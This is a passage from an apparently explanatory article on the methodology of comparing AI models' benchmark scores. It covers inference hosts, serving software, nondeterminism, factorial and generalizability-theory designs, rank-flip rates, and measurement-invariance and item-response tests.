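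Many of the faults had nothing to do with the model's ability. Some hosts returned empty answers, cut answers off well before the token limit, or rejected requests because they had received too many. Others had a lower limit than they advertised. Amazon's service, reached through OpenRouter, ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning effort whatever the evaluator requested. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, so an overloaded host made the model look weak. It did this to compare the hosts, and normally clears such errors before it publishes a model's score.

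*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar comparison that Artificial Analysis made in August 2025. Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort 32 times on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The table gives median scores for some of the hosts, as first published and after several hosts had made repairs.

| Host | First results | 20 August |
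|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Novita and others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

CompactifAI sells highly compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's problem was old software that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. The requests succeeded and the answers looked normal, so a customer could easily have published 80% as the model's high-effort score.

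The request format can also affect scores. Most hosts accept OpenAI's older ChatCompletions format, so one script can test many models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses format, and MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own format and ChatCompletions. Both companies were promoting their own formats, but 23 points is larger than most gaps between leading models, so it is worth trying a developer's own format before concluding that its model is poor at using tools.

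vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows one silent failure to its source. vLLM is a widely used program for running open models. On a test with about 4,000 requests, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls through Moonshot's own API but only 218 in vLLM. Kimi's prompt format needs an argument that adds a marker to show where the model's turn begins. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the arguments that the model's files declared openly, and this one wasn't among them. vLLM dropped it without an error message, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.

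The engineer found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending the finished text to vLLM, which made most of the failures disappear. After the engineer fixed it and made a second repair to the prompt format, valid calls rose to about 1,000. Moonshot's API accounted for part of the remaining difference, because it corrects some formatting before the input reaches the model and prevents the model from calling unavailable tools. Results from even a developer's own API may therefore reflect the software around the model as well as the model itself.

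### Serving software and repeated requests

Running a model on your own computers removes the host's influence on its scores, but the serving software can still affect them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in six serving programs, keeping the weights, prompts, hardware and sampling settings the same and the temperature at 0. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst program was about 3.3 points, and the largest was 16.6.

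The most extreme case was a small DeepSeek model, which scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt and penalized repeated words, although the researchers had asked for neither. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. These gains add up to more than the original gap, so they must partly overlap. Another model, Qwen3 4B, had nearly the same GSM8K score in all six programs.

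When the gaps between models were large, the choice of program rarely changed their order. It did change the order of one close pair on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3 4B was five questions ahead of the DeepSeek model in the reference program and one question behind it in another. Most programs gave exactly the same score on all 12 repetitions, so rerunning the models in one of them wouldn't have shown that the order depended on the program.

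Hosted models give less repeatable results than models run on your own hardware. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open models label sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each at temperature 0. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to different hosts. Depending on the model, only 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, every label was repeatable. Using the same host for every request would help but not solve the problem, because for five of the eight models most of the variation occurred within single hosts. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, also found that accuracy differed by up to 15% between ten runs of hosted models, despite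 settings that were supposed to make the output repeatable.

The main reason is that hosts process many customers' requests together, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison, 2025). The batch size changes with demand and affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so a different order gives a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

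### Checking a route before the comparison

The developer's own API is usually the best route for a controlled comparison, because it gives the most control with the least risk of a faulty copy of the model. An evaluator with private test questions may prefer another host for data security, and one who needs exact repeatability can run an open model on their own hardware. The same checks are worth running on every route before the main test.

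1. **Pin the version.** Use a model name with a date in it where one exists, since a name ending in "latest" can point to a new version at any time. With a service like OpenRouter, choose one host and switch off automatic substitution. On your own hardware, note the version of the serving software.
2. **Set every value explicitly.** This includes effort, token limit, temperature, top-p and any repetition penalty, wherever the route accepts them. A default can differ between hosts or change overnight.
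3. **Confirm that each value took effect.** Average token use should rise between low and high effort, and an answer should stop at a very low token limit. An impossible value, such as a temperature of 100, should produce an error. If the host answers normally, it may be ignoring the setting.
4. **Reproduce a known score.** Use the developer's published settings and a test that resembles the planned work, because a short quiz won't reveal faults in long answers or tool calls.
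5. **Log errors separately from wrong answers.** Failed requests that count as wrong lower a score just as cut-off answers do. Retry requests that the host rejected, but never retry an answer because it was wrong.
6. **Repeat on other days.** Alternate between the models within each session, so that a slow or faulty day is less likely to affect only one of them.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a public test for hosts that starts with steps 3 and 4. The company wrote it after finding that many of the odd scores people reported for its models came from wrong sampling settings. A host must first show that it enforces the required values, and then run benchmarks for which the company publishes its own scores. One published score is 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs. If the host also averages 32 runs of the 30 problems, the two scores should rarely differ by more than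 about 1 point by chance, so a host that scores 95% almost certainly has a fault.

In a consumer app, the evaluator can start a new chat for each question, turn off memory and record the date, subscription and mode, but can't pin the version or set most values. Wang and colleagues add that an app's terms of use may restrict automated testing. The app is still the right thing to test if customers will use it, preferably with all the competing apps tested over the same few days.

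## Test several settings and see whether the ranking holds

Several pairs of models in the earlier sections swapped ranks when the prompt, effort, harness or access route changed. A comparison under a single configuration can't show whether its ranking would also reverse. To find out, the evaluator has to run the models under several configurations and measure how much the gap between them changes.

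### The factorial design

In a factorial design, every model runs under every combination of the chosen settings, and each combination runs more than once. Two models, two prompts, two effort levels and two harnesses make 16 combinations, or 32 runs if each runs twice.

Changing one setting at a time from a baseline takes fewer runs, but it doesn't show how one setting changes the effect of another. For example, the harness influenced how much GPT-6 Astra gained from more effort.

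A factorial design also uses runs efficiently, because each run contributes to several comparisons. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) tested 39 olympiad-level maths problems with two prompts, reasoning on or off, and four temperatures. These 16 configurations produced 624 answers, so the comparison between reasoning on and reasoning off has 312 answers on each side. A single configuration has only 39 answers, so one problem changes its score by 2.6 percentage points. The study collected one answer per problem in each configuration, so it did not directly measure how much a configuration's score would change on a rerun.

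### A worked example

Suppose models A and B get these scores under three settings.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 64 | 58 | 64 |
| Model B | 66 | 65 | 64 | 65 |
| Average | 68 | 64.5 | 61 | 64.5 |
| A's lead | +4 | −1 | −6 | −1 |

A sum of squares measures how much of the variation in the table comes from each source. For the models, we square the difference between each model's average and the overall average, multiply by three because each model has three scores, and add the results. For the settings, we do the same with each setting's average, but multiply by two because each setting has two scores.

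model = 3 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.5

setting = 2 × (3.5² + 0² + 3.5²) = 49

The interaction is the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from the model's average and the setting's average. A's average is 0.5 below the overall average and setting 1's is 3.5 above it, so A's predicted score under setting 1 is 67.5. A scored 70, 2.5 more than predicted. Under setting 3, A scored 2.5 less than predicted. B's differences are the reverse of A's, and both models scored as predicted under setting 2.

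interaction = 4 × 2.5² = 25

The total is 75.5, of which the models account for 2%, the settings for 65% and the interaction for 33%.

The 49 for settings distorts the gap only if the models run under different settings. A leads by 6 points if its published score comes from setting 1 and B's from setting 3, but B leads by 8 if the settings are swapped. On average, B is just 1 point better.

The interaction makes the models change places. This is easy to overlook when a study only compares how much scores vary across settings with how much they vary across models. The average variance is 12.3 across settings and 4.4 across models. But Wang and colleagues, in their study of medical tasks, prove that when every model runs equally often in every harness, the interaction adds the same amount to both averages, so which one is larger depends only on the 49 for settings and the 1.5 for models. If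 A had scored 67.5, 64 and 60.5 and B had scored 68.5, 65 and 61.5, the average effect of the settings would be the same, yet B would lead by 1 point in every setting.

### Separating the interaction from noise

With one run per cell, some or all of the interaction's sum of squares of 25 could be noise. Suppose instead that each score in the table is the average of two runs that differ by 2 points. Each run is then 1 point from its average, so the sum of squares for noise is 12 over the 12 runs. The other sums of squares double because there are twice as many scores, which brings the interaction's to 50.

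Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences it contains, makes the two sums comparable. The interaction has 2 degrees of freedom and the noise has 6, so the results are 25 and 2, a ratio of 12.5. Chance alone would produce a ratio this large less than 1% of the time. If the two runs had come out 8 points apart, the ratio would have been only 0.8, and the reversal could easily have been chance.

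Too few reruns also make settings look more important than they are, because noisy averages differ even when the setting has no effect. A simple correction is

variance due to the setting = variance of the setting averages − rerun variance / runs per setting

If single runs under several settings have a variance of 20, and reruns of one setting have a variance of 16, the setting accounts for only the remaining 4. Its typical effect, measured as a standard deviation, is therefore 2 points. Using the full variance of 20 would overstate that effect as about 4.5 points.

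Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* how much this can matter when models judge which of two answers is better. They sent a Qwen model identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of the label was zero. With two calls per prompt, the uncorrected measure of prompt sensitivity was 0.041, and the corrected measure was close to zero.

They also compared two judges on 50 items. Before correction for random variation between calls, Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to the prompt than Gemma-3 (0.025 against 0.019), but after correction it was less sensitive (0.005 against 0.018). The reversal is fairly secure for those 50 items but less so for other items, because the interval that accounts for the choice of items just includes zero.

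Lowering the temperature does not remove the need to test several prompts. When Feng and colleagues reduced it from 1 to 0, Qwen's repeated answers became almost identical, but its corrected prompt sensitivity rose nearly fivefold. Suppose a judge model is slightly more likely to pick answer A with one wording and answer B with another. At temperature 1, it gives a mixture of verdicts with either wording. At temperature 0, it always picks A with the first wording and B with the second.

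### Choose the settings before seeing the scores

Someone who tries many configurations and publishes the best one gets a higher score even if the model is no better. Messing gives the expected gain as

gain = *e*(*K*) × standard deviation between configurations

where *K* is the number of tries and *e*(*K*) is the average highest value among *K* draws from a standard normal curve. It is about 0.85 for 3 tries, 1.5 for 10 and 2.0 for 27. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten configurations will look about 3 points better than the average one.

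Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena before its launch, according to a study that Messing cites. He estimates that picking the best of 27 could add 56 points to a model's rating if a single AI judge with one prompt replaced the human voters. Averaging over five prompts and three judges would reduce that gain to 32 points.

The best protection is to fix the list of settings before anyone sees a score. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) has the investigator decide which conditions would be acceptable substitutes for one another, so that other people can judge whether they agree. By that test, the list could include two clear wordings of the same instruction, but not a prompt that omits the required answer format.

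A single bad setting can dominate the result. Messing left a fifth prompt out of his MMLU analysis because it didn't ask for an answer letter, and many responses were cut off before giving one. If he had included it and marked those responses wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of under 3%.

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded a reason for every value they tested. Most of the values came from the defaults of a benchmark or an evaluation package. They labelled the less documented ones as a stress tier, so that readers could see the results without them. They stored the rules in a version-controlled file with a digital fingerprint, which would reveal later changes. They didn't register the rules with an outside body, and they chose which results to highlight after seeing the scores.

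Before testing, an evaluator can write a dated plan that lists the models, the settings, the number of reruns and the method for calculating the main result. The plan should also include a rule for dropping a configuration, for example if more than 5% of any model's answers are unreadable. Otherwise someone could use unreadable answers as an excuse to remove an unwelcome score.

### The rank-flip rate

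*SafetyRepro* measures how often two models change places:

rank-flip rate = smaller of (*N*_A, *N*_B) / *N*

*N*_A is the number of configurations in which A scores higher, *N*_B is the number in which B scores higher, and *N* is the total number of configurations, including ties. In the worked example, A leads in one configuration and B in two, so the rate is one third.

The reversal rate can't exceed one half, or one third with only three configurations. The example therefore has the highest possible rate, even though the ranking reversed in only one of three tests. The rate also ignores the size of the gap, so a reversal from 5 points ahead to 0.1 behind counts as much as one from 5 ahead to 10 behind. A report should therefore give the gap in each configuration alongside the rate.

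The reversal rate describes only the listed configurations. These aren't a random sample of the ones evaluators use, so the rate isn't the probability that a published ranking is wrong. Adding ten prompts that suit model A would change the rate without changing either model. A rate of zero means only that no reversal occurred among the listed configurations.

### What SafetyRepro found

*SafetyRepro* tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five safety or bias benchmarks. It varied the prompt template (four versions), the sampling settings (three), the number of worked examples (0, 3 or 5) and the scoring method. In free-form scoring, the model writes an answer and a script reads it. In probability scoring, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Sampling settings don't affect probability scoring, so there were 36 free-form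 configurations and 12 probability configurations, 48 in all. CrowS-Pairs allows only the 12 probability configurations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Configurations | Highest rank-flip rate for any pair | Orderings that occurred, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 48 | 0.48 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 0.44 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implied hate | 48 | 0.35 | 5 |
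| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 48 | 0.29 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 0.25 | 3 |

On XSTest, someone could get any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the right configuration. All six also occurred among the free-form configurations alone, and excluding configurations with too many unreadable answers did not eliminate any of them. Without sampling at temperature 0.7, which belongs to the stress tier, only five rankings occurred.

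On TruthfulQA, much of the instability comes from mixing the two scoring methods, which arguably measure different things. The highest rate falls from 0.48 to 0.36 when only free-form scoring is used, and to zero when only probability scoring is used. Some reversals may also be noise, since each benchmark used about 295 questions and even a one-question lead counts.

Li, Fan and Zhuang also found that an earlier version of their own software cut off the end of prompts that were too long, which removed the question. Correcting this and other faults changed individual scores by up to 51 points, raised Yi's average by 3.5 points and slightly lowered the averages of the other two models. In a factorial design, the fault would have looked like an interaction, so it helps to read some full prompts and answers before the main test.

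In a side experiment, Qwen2.5-7B ran in three evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in Stanford's HELM and 67.7% in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On BBQ it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. These gaps, 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, are as large as those between very different models.

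The packages score different things, so these gaps don't measure how much the software distorts a single test. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each package also used its own sample of 300 questions. A benchmark's name and a list of settings may therefore not be enough to reproduce a score.

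### Do these results apply to leading models?

All three models in the main test are small, and the researchers compressed them to about 4 bits per weight to fit them on an ordinary graphics card. To check the effect of compression, they repeated 54 of the tests at 16 bits. Half the scores changed by 1.7 points or less, but Yi's score in one XSTest configuration fell from 70.5% to 49.8%. The three models kept the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons, but these covered only the simplest configurations.

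They also tested larger versions of Qwen and Yi in four configurations, combining two prompts with both scoring methods where possible. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst scores.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Yi-1.5 9B | Yi-1.5 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 | 63.1 | 21.7 | 27.5 |
| BBQ | 44.5 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| ToxiGen | 21.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
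| XSTest | 34.6 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |

The larger models were much steadier on ToxiGen and XSTest, but not on TruthfulQA and BBQ, probably because the scoring method makes such a big difference on those two. The most striking result, the one on XSTest, is therefore the least likely to carry over to leading models. Many leading models also don't let users set a temperature, and the sixth ordering depended on temperature.

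Leading models can still change rank, as the harness studies show. But harness, effort and budget are more likely to matter for them than the wording of a multiple-choice question, and *SafetyRepro*'s rates shouldn't be used to estimate how often leading models change rank.

### Generalizability theory

A factorial design can also show how to spend the rest of the budget, using a method from generalizability theory. In 1951 the psychologist Lee Cronbach published a formula for a test's reliability (the share of the variation in scores that is real), which he later reconsidered in *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004). The classical theory behind such formulas treated all error as a single quantity. Generalizability theory divides the error by source, an approach that *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan,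 2003) traces to a 1972 book by Cronbach and three colleagues.

Brennan's standard example is a writing test in which each person writes on several topics and several raters mark each essay. A first study estimates variance components, which say how much a single mark varies because of each source. In the example, real differences between writers have a variance of 0.25. Some writers do better on some topics (0.15), some raters favour some writers (0.04), and the rest is 0.12. A second calculation uses these estimates to plan the actual test. For ranking people,

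error = 0.15 / topics + 0.04 / raters + 0.12 / (topics × raters)

reliability = 0.25 / (0.25 + error)

Using three topics and two raters gives each person six marks, with a reliability of 0.74. Six raters marking one essay also give six marks per person, but the reliability is only 0.59. One rater marking six essays gives 0.75. Topics add more error than raters do, so adding topics raises reliability more than adding raters.

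In a comparison of AI models, the models replace the writers, and questions and settings replace topics and raters. If one ignores the smaller terms,

variance of the gap = 2 × (*Q* / questions + *S* / settings + *R* / (questions × settings × runs))

*Q* is the variance from some questions being easier for some models than for others, *S* is the variance from the interaction between model and setting, and *R* is the variance between repeated answers to the same question. The average effect of a setting again cancels out of the comparison, but it would matter for a claim about one model's score, such as "scores above 80%".

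Here *Q* = 400 and *R* = 900, in squared points. The last two columns give the standard error of the gap when the interaction typically shifts a model's score by 2 points (*S* = 4) or by half a point (*S* = 0.25).

| Design | Answers per model | Large interaction | Small interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 setting, 1 run | 200 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 200 questions, 1 setting, 4 runs | 800 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
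| 800 questions, 1 setting, 1 run | 800 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 200 questions, 4 settings, 1 run | 800 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

For a given budget, adding settings helps most if the interaction is large, and adding questions helps most if it is small. Adding reruns helps least in both cases, though a few are still needed to estimate *R*.

For a buyer who will always use one prompt, the interaction doesn't count as error. Brennan calls this treating the condition as fixed. In the writing example, fixing the topics raises the reliability from 0.74 to 0.88, but the result then applies only to those topics.

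### Uses in AI evaluation

Messing applied the theory to the safety benchmark AILuminate, where the choice of AI judges was the largest source of variance. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full factorial design with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error by only another 5%.

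On MMLU, by contrast, the plan recommended after a 30-question pilot was to add new questions first, and new prompts once the 200 available questions ran out. At larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of using all the questions with a single prompt. At every budget, asking each question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the recommended plan.

Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. With those intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models did not overlap. When he also accounted for the choice of tasks and the interaction between model and harness, all 16 pairs overlapped. This is a good reason not to rely on a one-place difference in the leaderboard, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal.

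*How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through a case in which language models mark learners' English. Running one prompt on one model five times raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. The data are simulated, so these numbers illustrate the method but don't measure real models.

The tutorial estimates the variance between models as 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, because it includes only three models. Testing only three settings would give an equally vague estimate of how much settings matter. The tutorial recommends six to ten prompt wordings, which are easy to add. Its simulated marks also include a deliberate preference for long answers. This preference was the same in every configuration, so it could not be detected from the reliability figures, and a ranking distorted in this way can hold under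 every setting.

### A cheaper design for costly models

Testing agents under every combination of settings quickly becomes unaffordable. Astra's cheapest ARC-AGI-3 run cost $17,332, so testing two models in four configurations, with two runs of each, would cost about $277,000 at that price. Testing the settings on a small, cheap model doesn't help much, because settings can affect models differently.

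You can save money by running a balanced selection of the combinations. Two prompts, two effort levels and two harnesses make eight configurations, but these four contain every pair of values from two different settings exactly once. The results in the last column are invented.

| Prompt | Effort | Harness | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | medium | Y | −1 |
| 1 | high | X | +5 |
| 2 | medium | X | +4 |
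| 2 | high | Y | 0 |

A leads by an average of 4.5 points in harness X and trails by 0.5 in harness Y, a difference of 5 points. Its average lead is 2 points with either prompt, and changing the effort setting shifts it by only 1 point. The remaining money is therefore best spent on the harness. However, because this design runs only four of the eight configurations, it can't distinguish an effect of the harness from a joint effect of prompt and effort. Running the other four would separate the two.

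With more settings, testing half the combinations can work better. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studied five on-or-off choices in training small language models. It ran 16 of the 32 combinations twice each, which is enough to separate the effects of every choice and every pair of choices if joint effects of three or more are small. *TCARD* (2026) tested a much smaller share, using 21 of the 455 possible prompts to screen 15 optional instructions, three at a time. Those 21 prompts are enough to identify instructions worth studying further, but too few to estimate all 105 pairwise effects.

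When even four full runs per model are too many, the evaluator can vary the settings on a sample of the tasks:

1. Run both models on all the tasks in one configuration, chosen in advance.
2. Pick a quarter of the tasks at random and run both models on them in three other configurations.
3. Rerun the main configuration on the same quarter to measure the noise.

This takes about as much compute as two full runs per model, whereas running four configurations twice each would take as much as eight. It detects only large changes. With 100 tasks in the sample and the same rerun variance as before, the standard error of a change in the gap is at least √(4 × 900 / 100) = 6 points, so a change of less than about 12 points could be due to chance. If the gap changes by more than that under some configuration, the evaluator should run that configuration on all the tasks before naming a winner.

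## Test whether the benchmark measures the same thing under each setting

A benchmark can test different abilities under different settings even if two models keep the same ranking. For instance, an instruction to answer in ten words could turn a test of long calculations into a test of mental arithmetic. The same model might be better at both, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Psychologists have methods for detecting changes in what a test measures, which they developed to check whether a test works the same way for different groups of people.

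### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if equally able test-takers have the same chance of each score whatever group or condition they are in. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* gives the formal definition, which the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993:

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

*X* is the test-taker's answers, *ξ* is ability, *g* is the group, and *F* is the distribution of the answers. The definition requires test-takers of equal ability to have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In an AI evaluation, the groups can be settings, such as default and brief answers, or families of models. One group can still score higher than another if the groups differ in ability.

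To test for invariance, researchers usually assume a factor model, in which the score on part *i* of a test is

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

The intercept *α*ᵢ is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, the loading *λ*ᵢ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and *ε*ᵢ is noise. Invariance has several levels, which are defined using these terms.

| Level | What stays the same across settings | What an evaluator can compare |
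|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which parts of the test go with which ability | No scores, only whether the test has the same structure |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | The gap between two models under one setting with their gap under another |
| Strong (or scalar) | The structure, loadings and intercepts | One model's score under one setting with another model's score under another |

Suppose a coding score equals 50 + 10 × ability with default answers and 40 + 10 × ability with brief ones. Two models that differ by one unit of ability are 10 points apart under either setting, so the gaps are comparable, but a default score isn't comparable with a brief one. If the second formula were 40 + 5 × ability, the gap would shrink to 5 points although neither model had changed. (Meredith's full definition is stricter still, because it also requires the noise to have the same distribution.)

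Comparing two models under one shared setting requires invariance between the models, which can also fail. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training that raises a model's accuracy by 10 points in law therefore adds about 1.3 points to its total, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.2, so two models with equal totals may differ in general ability.

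Researchers normally test the levels in order. They fit the factor model to both groups, refit it with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well, and check how much worse the fit gets each time. Large samples make even trivial differences statistically significant, so many researchers use the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, and accept a drop of up to about 0.01 per step. That rule comes from simulations with hundreds of test-takers and can't be relied on for a comparison of 20 models.

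Even the starting statistical model may fit badly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 AI models 300 questions about their own behaviour, 30 times each. The answers formed the same five clusters in both halves of the runs, but the fit index was only 0.65, when researchers usually want at least 0.90. If the statistical model starts with such a poor fit, a small further fall is weak evidence about invariance.

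When only a few questions have intercepts that differ between groups, researchers can estimate those intercepts separately for each group and base the comparison on the other questions. This approach, called partial invariance, works if the other questions are unaffected and still cover the whole ability. For example, if an evaluator excludes every long calculation because requiring brief answers makes those questions harder, the comparison no longer covers long calculations.

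### Item response theory

Most benchmark questions are marked right or wrong, and a straight line suits them badly because it can predict a success rate above 100%. Item response theory uses an S-shaped curve. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, use its three common versions, of which the fullest is

*P*(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

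Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The discrimination *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly, for example by guessing. The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets *a* to 1 and *c* to 0, so a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Difficulty corresponds to the intercept in the factor model, and discrimination to the loading.

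The Rasch model becomes a model of settings with three more terms:

log-odds of success = *θ* − *b* − *s* − *d* − *e*

*s* is the difficulty the new setting adds to every question for every model, *d* is the further difficulty it adds to one question for every model, and *e* is the further difficulty it adds to one question for one model. All three are zero under the default setting.

For example, take two questions of difficulty 0, model A with ability 1 and model B with ability 0.

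| Effect of the new setting | A's expected score | B's expected score | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| Both questions are 1 unit harder for both models | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| Question 1 is 2 units harder for both models | 50.0% | 31.0% | 19.0 |
| Question 1 is 3 units harder for A only | 42.5% | 50.0% | −7.5 |

If the setting affects both models alike, A stays ahead when both run under it, although its lead may change. This holds for any number of questions, because in the Rasch model the more able model is more likely to answer each one correctly. Comparing scores across settings is still misleading, because in both cases where the effect is shared, A scores 50% under the new setting, the same as the weaker B scores under the default.

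If a setting makes a question harder for only one of the models being compared, there is an interaction between setting and model, and the models' ranking can reverse. The comparison is then not a valid measure of the ability the benchmark was meant to test.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared four benchmarks with paraphrased versions of the same questions and found that paraphrasing changed scores but mostly preserved rankings. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending for a passage, paraphrasing lowered the scores of uncontaminated base models by about 21 points. Yet across all four benchmarks, the rankings of 47 public models on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation that gave half the models an advantage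 on half the questions, the order changed little until the advantage reached about 16 points. Paraphrasing can still have a large effect on an individual model. One that the creators of the data had deliberately trained on the GSM8K test questions fell 17 places when the questions were paraphrased.

No analysis of the answers can separate *s* from a loss of ability, because making every question one unit harder has the same effect as making every model one unit weaker. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compares models' cultural knowledge in different languages, deals with this by assuming that each question is equally hard in every language, so any change in the answers counts as a change in the model's ability. Dhar and colleagues' results, described below, suggest that this assumption often fails.

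### A Mantel-Haenszel test on one question

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier in one group or condition than in another for test-takers of equal ability. The Mantel-Haenszel test is a common way to look for it.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that an instruction to be brief makes one long calculation harder relative to the rest of the benchmark. The evaluator sorts many models into three ability bands using anchor questions, which the setting shouldn't affect, such as questions with one-word factual answers. The models in each band then make a total of 100 attempts at the calculation with default answers and 100 with brief ones.

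| Ability band | Right with default answers | Right with brief answers | Drop in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 25 | 15 | 2.00 |
| Middle | 70 | 50 | 20 | 2.33 |
| High | 90 | 80 | 10 | 2.25 |

The odds of success are right answers divided by wrong ones. In the low band, they are 40/60 with default answers and 25/75 with brief ones, which gives a ratio of 2. To combine the bands, the test uses

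common odds ratio = Σ(default right × brief wrong / *N*) / Σ(default wrong × brief right / *N*)

where *N* is the number of trials in a band, here 200. The top adds up to 15 + 17.5 + 9 = 41.5 and the bottom to 7.5 + 7.5 + 4 = 19, so the common odds ratio is about 2.18. For models of equal ability, the odds of getting this question right are roughly twice as high with default answers.

The American testing company ETS converts this ratio to its own scale:

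−2.35 × ln(2.18) = −1.84

The minus sign means the question is harder with brief answers. ETS counts DIF as large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and reliably above 1. If all 600 trials are independent, the standard error is about 0.45 and this question narrowly qualifies. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 1.5 to 3.2.

The drop ranges from 10 to 20 points, while the odds ratios are nearly equal. A setting may therefore appear to affect strong and weak models differently because scores are capped at 100%. It helps to check both scales before deciding that a setting favours strong models.

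The result depends heavily on the choice of anchors. If the evaluator had sorted the models by their total scores with default answers and then used the same bands for brief answers, a setting that made every question harder would have produced DIF on every question. The test can also miss an effect that reverses between bands. If brevity helped strong models and hurt weak ones, the two effects could cancel in the common odds ratio, so it helps to check each band separately.

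This test shows only that brevity makes the question harder for models in general. To find out whether brevity hurts model A more than model B, the evaluator has to calculate an odds ratio for each model and compare the two.

### Tests of scoring methods and question formats

Few studies have applied these methods to model settings. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, came close by changing only how the software scored the answers. They gave 18 open models 2,399 multiple-choice questions with lettered options. One scoring method compared the probabilities each model assigned to the letters, and the other compared the probabilities it assigned to the full text of the options.

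Their statistical model adds a term to the Rasch model for how well each question suits each model. When they scored labels, questions that suited the same models were more likely to share a correct label. Agreement rose by 0.06 for 17 of the models (95% interval 0.04 to 0.09) and by 0.09 for all 18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The effect is modest, but it must come from the marking because the prompt was identical. Part of it may be because labels are shorter than full answers.

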